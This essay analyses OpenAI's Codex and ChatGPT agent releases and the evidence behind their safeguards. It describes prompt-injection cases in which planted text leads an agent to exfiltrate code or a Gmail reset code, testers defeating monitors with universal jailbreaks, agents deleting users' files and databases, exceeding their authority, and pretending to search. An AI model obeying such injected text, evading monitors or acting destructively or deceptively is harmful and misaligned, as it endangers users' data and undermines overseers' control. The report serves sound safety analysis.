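The same page gives an example of an attack. A user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report includes a request to run a command and show the result, but the command sends the user's latest code change to the attacker's server. Blocking requests that send information would stop this attack, though a cleverer one could hide the stolen data in the address of a page that Codex fetches. A list of permitted sites would limit where the data could go, but Codex could still read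 hostile text on a permitted site, and OpenAI's ready-made list includes GitHub. Willison thought the approach sensible because internet access was off by default and users could restrict it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published that September, explained the decision. OpenAI had kept the network off while it gathered early feedback, and users "told us they understand these risks" and wanted to choose for themselves. For example, some needed the agent to install software they had forgotten to include during setup. OpenAI did learn from deployment that the restriction was inconvenient, but that is not evidence that removing it was safe. It cited no data on attacks or incidents, and the first 18 days could hardly have produced any data on online attacks, because Codex had been offline while it worked.

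Prompt injection remained a risk in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that, in OpenAI's tests that month, attacks hidden in material such as web pages and code repositories succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Local use and its two settings

In April 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal on the developer's own machine. The isolated version followed a month later, so Codex did not simply move from OpenAI's containers to users' computers. When OpenAI warned in May that an agent running locally could accidentally destroy data or misconfigure the computer, it already offered a local agent.

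In September 2025, OpenAI expanded local use by rebuilding the terminal program and adding an extension for code editors. On 15 September it published the safety results for GPT-5-Codex, a model that could run locally or in the cloud. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* credits community feedback for the redesign, but this feedback concerned how developers worked, and OpenAI cited no safety findings from it. OpenAI acknowledged that web search and network connections would expose the local agent to more untrusted text. GPT-5-Codex ignored 98 per cent of attacks in the coding test, the same as codex-1.

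On a developer's machine, the operating system enforces the sandbox. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes versions for macOS, Linux and Windows. Users control it through two settings. The sandbox mode determines what commands can do:

- In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in the project's folder and run routine commands there, with the network off by default.
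- In full access mode, which OpenAI labels "danger-full-access", it has no sandbox.

The approval policy determines when Codex asks the user for approval. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a set known to be safe. Under "on-request", it asks only before going beyond the sandbox. Under "never", it does not ask, so any action the sandbox blocks fails. This policy is quite safe in read-only mode but dangerous with full access, where nothing is blocked.

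The table shows what happens under the usual default and under the least restrictive combination when a user asks Codex to install a package (ready-made software) and then run the project's tests.

| Step | Workspace-write, on-request | Full access, never |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the project's files | Codex proceeds | Codex proceeds |
| Download and install the package | Codex asks, because it needs the network | Codex proceeds |
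| Run the tests | Codex proceeds inside the sandbox | Codex proceeds with no sandbox |
| A test tries to clear a remote database | The sandbox blocks the connection | The test clears the database if it has the necessary password |

Even the default has a weak point at installation. Packages often run their own scripts while being installed. A request to install a package outside the sandbox may look routine, but if the user approves it, those scripts also run without the sandbox's limits.

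OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the default combination for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and read-only mode for other folders. Codex thus gets more freedom where its changes are easier to undo. In workspace-write mode, the sandbox also protects the folder that stores the project's history, so a mistaken command inside the sandbox cannot erase the earlier versions.

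### Later models and the first High rating for cybersecurity

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could work on a single task for much longer than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while they were working. OpenAI therefore trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. It also created a test of whether models avoid destroying data. Scores on this test rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. OpenAI appears to have first observed the destructive behavior in training runs, and did not attribute the observation to customers.

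GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December. Based on tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) rated it below High in cybersecurity, as OpenAI had rated its predecessors, but predicted that models would soon reach that level.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Sam Altman wrote that it was the first that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and could not rule it out. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It solved none of the challenges in a separate planning test run by Irregular, an outside security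 company.

Because of the rating, OpenAI restricted who could use the model's hacking capabilities. Users who logged in had these capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. OpenAI could send risky requests to a weaker model and suspend accounts. People who often did high-risk work, such as searching for exploitable flaws, had to verify their identity through a new programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the programme as a pilot that would change as the company learned from participants. Earlier restrictions on Codex had mostly limited what the agent could reach, while the new ones also depended on who was using it.

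OpenAI launched the model knowing that people could get around parts of this system. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six techniques that worked on every example request they were given. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that it did not need to delay the launch over these findings, because the techniques were hard to find and other safeguards remained.

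OpenAI based the High rating and the decision to release the model mainly on tests, but it also drew on evidence from use. Its tests of how the model handled cybersecurity requests included real usage data. It had also monitored its own staff's use of Codex for five months, and saw signs that the model had little tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for such independence, so its defence relied on the model lacking an ability that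 the company could not yet measure well. Because OpenAI clarified the rule only when a launch might have broken it, the rule gives outsiders little assurance.

### Reversible and irreversible work

The user mainly checks Codex's work after it is done, rather than before an action as with Operator. This suits most programming, because a change in an isolated copy of the code affects nobody until the user accepts it, and version control can undo it later. One review can also replace hundreds of interruptions, though the user then has a lot to read at once.

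Reviewing an agent's log afterwards does not protect the user when a command has permanent effects. By the time the user reads the log, the agent may have leaked a password or deleted files that have no backup. In July 2026 several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their data. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said the agent had removed almost all the files on his Mac, and Bruno Lemos, a developer, said it had run destructive tests that cleared a live database, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. A third user recovered his files only because he had backups.

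Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated a handful of the file deletions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he said they happened most often in full access mode, with no sandbox and without Auto-review, a setting in which a second model checks risky requests. The model tried to make the name for the user's home folder point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

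Unlike the decision to allow internet access, this diagnosis came from harm in real use, although the general danger was already known. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes a June system card in which OpenAI reported a 0.019 per cent rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulations, about six times the rate for GPT-5.5. If that rate applied to each task, a million tasks would produce about 190 such cases.

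In May 2026, two months before the deletions, OpenAI published settings for its own staff's use of Codex (OpenAI, 2026). They did not allow full access. Codex had to run in read-only or workspace-write mode, and the settings restricted which sites it could reach. Customers could still turn the sandbox off.

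## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: more tools and more users

Operator could act on websites but had no other tools, and Codex could run programs but at first worked offline. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, had a browser and a terminal and could read users' accounts with other services. It also did the work of deep research, an OpenAI product that reads many web pages and writes a long report. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported that OpenAI had merged the teams behind Operator and deep research to build the agent.

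### Why the combination is riskier

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the agent's tools. The agent uses a visual browser to click and type on web pages, as Operator did. A text browser lets it read large amounts of material more efficiently, and a terminal lets it run code, for example to analyse data or build a spreadsheet. Connectors link it to accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. The tools share one virtual computer, so the agent can download a file with one and open it with another.

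An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads the attacker's instructions, can access private data, and can send that data out. ChatGPT agent could do all three within one task. OpenAI gives an example on its help page in which a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching restaurants, the agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website.

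The connectors did not let the agent send emails or change calendar entries. To do either, it had to ask the user to log in through the browser. This restriction limited the damage an attacker could do inside an account but did little to prevent data theft, because the agent could read a message through a connector and then type its contents into a form on another site.

Operator had a similar weakness when a user was logged in to email in its browser. ChatGPT agent made such access routine and added more ways to use it. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards significantly reduced the risk, but that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's because it had more tools and more users.

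OpenAI kept Operator's main safeguards, including confirmations, takeover mode, watch mode, refusals, blocked websites and automated monitoring for prompt injection. It added limits on the terminal and memory, and much stronger protections against biological misuse.

### What OpenAI had learned from Operator

By July 2025 people had been using Operator for almost six months. In the launch post for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported one clear finding: many requests to Operator were better suited to deep research. This was a reason to combine the two products. The finding meets the test for learning from deployment because real use changed what OpenAI built next, but it was about demand rather than safety.

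OpenAI did not document any safety lesson from Operator's users as explicitly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) presents the added safeguards as a response to new risks from changes such as terminal access and a larger audience, which the company could foresee without observing Operator's users. Some prompt injection tests used past attacks, but those attacks came from red-teaming. Real conversations did influence one test of whether the model refuses to produce prohibited content, such as threats, but that test covers what the model writes and is much less informative about what an agent does in a browser.

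OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of a safety fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the American government, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a prompt injection to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on sites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. NIST, the US standards agency, also credited CAISI's research with security improvements at OpenAI.

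CAISI attacked the released product, but its staff were looking for flaws rather than using the agent for everyday tasks, and OpenAI could have given them the same access without a public launch. The episode is good evidence for the value of outside testing, but weaker evidence that releasing an agent to the public makes it safer.

### The launch restrictions

Watch mode applied when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account. OpenAI wanted a person present in case the agent made a mistake or followed planted instructions. Once triggered, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. This makes sense because an agent that has read a private email can still leak it after moving on to a harmless site. But as OpenAI described it, the rule covered only the visual browser, so an agent that read the same mailbox through a connector apparently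 did not trigger it.

The terminal could use the internet only to fetch images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones, along with their metadata. With open access, an agent could send out a private file with a single command, and the user would see nothing unusual in the browser. As with Codex, even a request that only fetches a page can leak data, so it was important to restrict what the terminal could download as well as the type of request.

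OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from a user's earlier conversations, so that a prompt injection could not extract them. A user can leave an email account disconnected for a task, but may not remember everything they have told ChatGPT over the past year. Without memory, the agent knew less about the user's preferences, which made it less useful as a personal assistant.

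OpenAI trained the agent to refuse bank transfers and some other financial tasks because mistakes could have serious consequences. Unlike the limits on the terminal and memory, this restriction depended on the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's test of high-stakes financial tasks, the agent refused 89 per cent of the time, less often than either version of Operator. When the agent did not refuse, confirmations and watch mode were the remaining safeguards against an unwanted transfer.

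OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the rules on watch mode, the terminal and memory, but did not say this about bank transfers. Watch mode was the only case where it linked a possible change to "what we learn from deployment", along with progress on other safeguards. It set no measure, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, that would justify relaxing any of these rules. OpenAI later changed some of them, and without a measure set in advance it is harder to judge whether it did so because of evidence or for convenience.

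### Confirmations before critical actions

OpenAI had published only an average recall for Operator's confirmations, but it reported critical actions separately for ChatGPT agent. The agent asked for confirmation in 100 per cent of test cases involving financial transactions or changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and in 99.9 per cent of those involving high-stakes messages.

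Recall across all relevant actions was 91.0 per cent. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many successes as failures. The results suggest that most missed confirmations involved less serious actions.

OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. A score of 99.9 per cent implies at least several hundred trials, though these could have been repeated attempts at a few scenarios. Even if the agent had asked before each of 1,000 independent purchases, the true rate of missed confirmations could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. With millions of potential users, that rate could mean many unapproved purchases.

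The choice of test cases matters at least as much as their number. Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler when he asked it only to find the cheapest ones. If every financial case in OpenAI's test began with a clear order to buy something, a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model avoids that kind of mistake. OpenAI trained the model and ran the test, and outsiders cannot check how closely the test resembled the training examples.

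OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. An agent that leaked data in 10 per cent of such tasks would still have a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight (0.9^8), and one that leaked data in 30 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance. The result therefore rules out an agent that leaks data most of the time, but not one that leaks it too often for users to accept.

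Elsewhere in the system card, when discussing its tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI warned that its method of calculating margins of error can make results from very small test sets look too certain, especially when scores are near 0 or 100 per cent. It gave no margins of error for the confirmation tests, where the scores were almost perfect.

### A High rating without definitive evidence

ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in the biological and chemical category of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help novices (people with basic relevant training) create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several increases that each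 look minor can together bring a model to the threshold.

This reasoning complicates OpenAI's March argument for iterative deployment, which treated small steps between systems as reassuring because lessons from one would apply to the next. In biology, a model could become dangerous gradually, without any single release seeming to require action.

The evidence on the agent's abilities was mixed. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They found it roughly as capable as o3 on most tasks but better when an answer required information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts judged its biological knowledge to be close to a specialist's. It did less well on tasks that required tools, and it still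 made errors that could delay a person with some experience by months.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, explained why the company acted anyway. According to Nolan, he argued that materials are less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on few people having the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. An agent without safeguards could partly make up for a lack of that expertise. Barak was not certain that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections.

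Definitive evidence may also be impossible to get, because the threshold for High is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the definition does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

Learning from use works when people can survive and correct the failures, so it fits awkwardly with a precautionary rating. An unwanted $31 grocery order can teach OpenAI something about confirmations, but nobody could accept a biological attack as a way to learn how to improve a safeguard. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejected waiting to see whether an attack occurred before deciding how much protection was enough. The company's head of safety said it essentially needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk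 are imminent* (2025).

Deployment can still improve the safeguards. By June, OpenAI had introduced early versions of its biological protections on models such as o3, which it rated below High and which did not yet need the full protections. The company said that lessons from these deployments had significantly improved its technical systems and helped it fix problems in human review. This is a sensible use of iterative deployment, and probably the closest the July launch came to using a safety lesson from real use. But OpenAI gave no example of a problem it had found and no figure for the improvement.

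OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier also checked all of the agent's traffic for content related to biology, and passed anything relevant to a slower model that judged whether it was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, this second model had a recall of 84 per cent and a precision of 65 per cent, so it missed about one dangerous case in six, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted that these safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, and planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists.

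OpenAI's case for release also relied heavily on its ability to ban users. It expected that anyone trying to build a weapon would need to question the agent persistently over weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice. Bans would be much less useful if someone could get what they needed in a few sessions or spread their questions over many accounts.

In one experiment, people without specialist training answered questions about producing two dangerous biological agents, with and without the protected version of ChatGPT agent. With access, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent for one biological agent and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent for the other. OpenAI concluded that access did not have a large effect. The company had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a smaller one remains possible. Because the safeguards were switched on, the study provides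 little evidence about what the model could do without them.

The precautionary rating became normal practice. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* shows that the company also treated that model and GPT-5.5 as High in biology in 2026.

### Outside testers and the bug bounty

Before launch, several cybersecurity organisations tried to make the agent leak data through prompt injection. To avoid helping future attackers, OpenAI published no details of their attacks, so readers cannot judge how hard the agent was to defeat.

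OpenAI published more about the biological tests, in which testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of prohibited questions. Sixteen experienced testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company either fixed these or decided after review that the content was allowed. To check enforcement, it also sent two days of the testers' activity through its normal review process, and staff banned the account of every tester active in that period.

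The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all of them, but it had not yet given the institute the updated system to test again when it published the system card. The institute had advantages that real attackers would lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning. In September, OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a new universal attack would probably trigger enough warnings to get banned.

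FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on similar tests and found three ways to get past some of the defences, but none that got past all of them. It considered the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the other defences.

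On launch day, the company invited applications for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten prohibited questions on biology and chemistry. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after launch. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. This is reasonable for information about weapons, but it means the public cannot learn from the programme unless OpenAI publishes the results. In July 2026, OpenAI made a later version of the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

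### Who got access, and what they found

Operator had started with American Pro subscribers. OpenAI planned to give Pro users access to ChatGPT agent by the end of launch day, and Plus and Team users access within a few days. Plus costs $20 a month, a tenth of the price of Pro. OpenAI finished this part of the rollout on 24 July and apologised for the delay, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*. Enterprise and education customers got access on 8 August. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait, and OpenAI did not explain why in the launch post.

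These stages were too short to provide much evidence about safety. OpenAI apologised for the week between the first Pro users and the last Plus users getting access, which suggests it had not planned that week as an observation period. Two other limits may have done more to reduce exposure. Pro subscribers could make 400 requests a month and most others 40, and the agent was off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. But OpenAI said those administrators' compliance logs included conversations with the agent and not its individual actions, which limited how well they could supervise it.

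PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent that can make as many* quotes Sam Altman calling the agent "cutting edge and experimental" and advising against uses that were high-stakes or involved a lot of personal information until OpenAI could study and improve it "in the wild". He recommended giving it only the access each task required. This advice is in tension with the launch post, where the first suggested request was for the agent to look at the user's calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings.

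Altman defended the release as a way to begin "learning from contact with reality". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent with* conceded he might be right, but predicted that with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users there would almost certainly be victims. Only paying customers could use the agent, so fewer people were at risk. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, later listed no known incidents involving it. That is mildly reassuring, but people whose data an agent has leaked may never find out, or may not know the agent was responsible.

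Early reviewers found the agent much more capable than Operator, though often slow. In Every's *Vibe check OpenAI enters the browser wars with ChatGPT agent*, it went through 1,300 emails and many online posts in about 15 minutes and wrote a 2,000-word report on customers' most common complaints. In MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent*, it read 33 issues of a newsletter, working for an hour without interrupting the user. Both tasks show why people would want such an agent and how they would come to use it with little supervision. An attacker could easily plant an instruction in a mailbox full of customer messages, and few people will watch a screen for an hour.

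Other results were less impressive. Futurism's *Double Agent* noted that in OpenAI's own launch video, the agent planned a tour of American baseball stadiums and put one stop in the Gulf of Mexico. The agent also took almost an hour to order cupcakes. The newsletter Understanding AI repeated a grocery test in which Operator had put only 13 of 16 items in the cart, even after the reviewer corrected its reading of the list. ChatGPT agent did much better, but the reviewer still thought it made too many mistakes to be worth using for shopping.

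## The same safety tests on three successive agents

Between January and July 2025, OpenAI ran some of the same safety tests on three agents: Operator with GPT-4o, Operator with o3, and ChatGPT agent. The results are a rough natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher planned. If OpenAI's method works as the company describes, each agent should be at least as well protected as the one before.

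### The switch to o3 in May 2025

On 23 May 2025, four months after launching Operator, OpenAI replaced the agent's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model. Most of the product stayed the same. OpenAI wrote in an addendum to o3's system card that it had not changed the prompt injection monitor.

The new model had more safety training than other versions of o3, including examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. But OpenAI used the same datasets and techniques as for the first Operator, so the comparison mostly shows what happens when a stronger model receives similar safety training. The addendum does not mention any training data or tests based on Operator's first four months of use.

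The new model completed more tasks. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025), its success rate on the OSWorld desktop test rose from 38.1 to 42.9 per cent, and OpenAI thought flaws in the automatic grading might be hiding a gain closer to 20 points. On WebArena, which uses imitation websites, VentureBeat reported a rise from 48.1 to 62.9 per cent. But in January OpenAI had published a score of 58.1 per cent for the first model, which would make the gain about 5 points instead of 15.

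In tests of illicit activities and prohibited purchases, the share of harmful requests that Operator refused also rose, from 97 to 100 per cent. Over-refusals, in which it declined a harmless request, fell from 30 to 13 per cent. Making a model more cautious usually means that it accepts fewer harmful requests but declines more harmless ones, and making it less cautious usually does the reverse. Because both errors fell, the new model was probably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

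The large improvement reported on StrongREJECT, an academic test of attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, is more doubtful. The addendum lists a score of 0.97 for the new model and 0.37 for the first Operator, but in January OpenAI had reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for the ordinary GPT-4o chat model. The two documents also name different scoring methods, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

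Confirmation recall rose from 92 to 94 per cent, and Operator now asked before every financial transaction in the test. Across the 607 tasks OpenAI used in January, that would be about 12 fewer missed confirmations. If the two runs were independent, two equally good models would show a gap at least this large roughly one time in six. OpenAI again gave no precision figure, so the new model may simply have asked more often.

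The model's susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23 to 20 per cent. The test had only 31 scenarios, so the change is about one scenario, too small to show that the stronger model was more resistant.

### Three agents compared

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July, it published scores for all three agents on five tests. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent behaved as it should.

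| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Resisting leaks of data in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Resisting leaks that require fetching data | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Confirmation recall | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |

The first three tests involve prompt injections that the agent encounters in its visual browser. In the first, a page contains instructions unrelated to the user's task. In the second, an attacker tries to obtain information already in the conversation, such as an address the user has typed. In the third, the attacker seeks data that the agent would have to retrieve, for example by opening an email.

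Only the first score, for resistance to irrelevant instructions, improved with each agent, as the share of these instructions that succeeded fell from 18 to 5 per cent. Resistance to leaking data already in the conversation hardly changed. Resistance to leaks that require fetching data rose by 17 points with o3 and then fell by 8 with ChatGPT agent, on which a third of these attacks worked. This is the most worrying result, because ChatGPT agent can access users' email and files.

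ChatGPT agent also failed to refuse 11 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as bank transfers, compared with 2 per cent for Operator with o3. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases in these tests, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. If each test had 100 independent cases, chance would be unlikely to explain the decline in financial refusals but could easily explain the 8-point decline in resistance to leaks.

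The confirmation scores are the least useful for comparing the agents. In the July system card, OpenAI reported recall of 90.8 per cent for Operator with GPT-4o and 92.1 per cent for Operator with o3. It had earlier reported 92 and 94 per cent for the same two agents. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancies, which are about as large as the differences between the agents.

OpenAI considered ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0 per cent an underestimate. If half of the apparent failures were errors in the test, the true score would be about 95.5 per cent. But the same errors may also have lowered the scores of the two earlier agents, so correcting them would not necessarily put ChatGPT agent ahead.

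OpenAI also stressed that the prompt injection results measure only the model's behaviour, without the other protections that users have. If a monitor caught 99 per cent of attacks, as OpenAI reported for Operator's monitor, the success rate of attacks that require fetching data would fall from 33 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If it caught only 79 per cent, as Operator's did before an update prompted by testers' discoveries, the rate would fall to about 7 per cent. Both estimates assume that the monitor is as good at catching attacks that deceive the agent as it is at catching attacks in general, but an attack subtle enough to deceive one model may well get past another.

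ChatGPT agent scored below Operator with o3 on four of the five tests, and OpenAI released it to more people and with more tools. The company added protections outside the model, such as limits on the terminal, but did not say whether they made up for the lower scores. It also did not require a new agent to match the previous one's scores before release.

### Too many changes at once

The results cannot show why some scores fell, because the model, its training and its tools all changed between May and July. Training the agent to finish longer tasks may have made it less likely to stop or refuse. The extra tools may have given it more ways to carry out an attacker's instructions. OpenAI may also have made the agent less cautious about financial tasks to reduce over-refusals, but it published no over-refusal rate for ChatGPT agent.

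OpenAI published no test of the new model with only Operator's browser, or of Operator's o3 model with the new tools. Such tests could have separated these explanations. If the new model had resisted leaks well with the browser alone, the tools would be the likely cause of the decline.

It is also unclear how much public use contributed to the improvements. The visual browser tests came from red-teaming, so the steady improvement on irrelevant instructions may mostly reflect the testers' work. To measure how much deployment contributed, OpenAI would have to compare agents trained with and without examples from real use, or at least disclose which examples came from users.

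### Why tests based on old failures can mislead

A test made from an older model's failures tends to make the next model look like a bigger improvement than it is. Suppose two models each fall for 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, but only ten attacks work on both. Both models score 90 per cent on the full set. On a test made of the 100 attacks that fooled the first model, the first scores zero and the second scores 90 per cent.

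*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that anyone can build a test on which a model scores zero, as long as the model makes some errors. Absolute scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do.

Phang, Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used 18 models, one at a time, to filter the easy questions out of four standard tests of language understanding. Scores generally fell as the filtering models got stronger. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, but none scored above 45 per cent on the questions left by the strongest filter. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. These systems were much simpler than Operator,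 but selecting attacks by whether they deceived a particular agent can distort comparisons in the same way.

OpenAI's January test of 31 past failures therefore favoured later versions of Operator's model. It is harder to tell which agent the July tests favoured, because OpenAI did not say which one the testers had attacked to produce the scenarios. If they attacked Operator with GPT-4o, its scores are unfairly low and the results overstate the progress since then. If they attacked an early version of ChatGPT agent, the results may understate progress.

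Developers also train new models to resist the failures they know about. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it had taken its prompt injection tests from the same data it used for training, so the scores do not show how well the model resists new attacks. Old failures also reveal little about the risks of new tools. Operator had no connectors or terminal in January 2025, so nobody could have collected attacks that exploited them in the product.

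Tests based on past failures are useful for checking whether a known weakness has returned, but OpenAI's researchers later found them much less reliable for predicting how a new model will behave in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared two ways of predicting how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. One used difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and the other used a representative sample of real conversations with the previous model. The researchers removed identifying details from these conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. After release, they checked both predictions against real use.

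When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. Replaying ordinary conversations did so in 12 of 13. The sample is small and the comparison covers chat, so it does not show that the July 2025 agent tests were equally poor at predicting direction. The replay method can also be badly wrong about frequency. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

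Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files, websites and accounts that may have changed. Connecting an unreleased agent to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tried to solve this using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI staff, with a second model imitating the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the project's files and records of earlier tool use, another model could not reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

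The replay method gives OpenAI a good reason to learn from deployment, since conversations with a released model provide realistic material for testing the next one. But the researchers warned that their results do not show that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. The move from Operator to ChatGPT agent was a change of this kind, because ChatGPT agent added a terminal, and conversations with Operator, which had only a browser, contain no examples of terminal use.

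### Later tests and broken comparisons

OpenAI discontinued the 2025 series of confirmation scores. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, it moved the detailed rules on confirmations out of the model's training and into written instructions, which it can update quickly and developers can partly customise. It also introduced a new version of the confirmation test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a general recall score on this version of 94 per cent for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 91 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Recall on the new test had therefore stopped improving, but these figures do not show whether GPT-5.5 was better at asking for confirmation than the first Operator.

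Even scores with the same label can change between system cards. On prompt injections delivered through connectors, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1's score as 78.1 per cent in March 2026 and 64.9 per cent in April. It warns that it tests the latest versions of older models, so their scores may vary. GPT-5.4's score of 99.8 per cent is a gain of 21.7 points over the March figure but 34.9 points over the April one. GPT-5.5 then scored lower, at 96.3 per cent.

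OpenAI has since started using new attacks as well. TechRepublic reported that its August 2026 tests included direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. An attacker that can adapt to each model avoids some of the problems of a fixed list.

OpenAI still builds tests around earlier failures. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it created a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests it had created after training. It also added that the absence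 of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

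## After ChatGPT agent's launch: prompt injection and the launch restrictions

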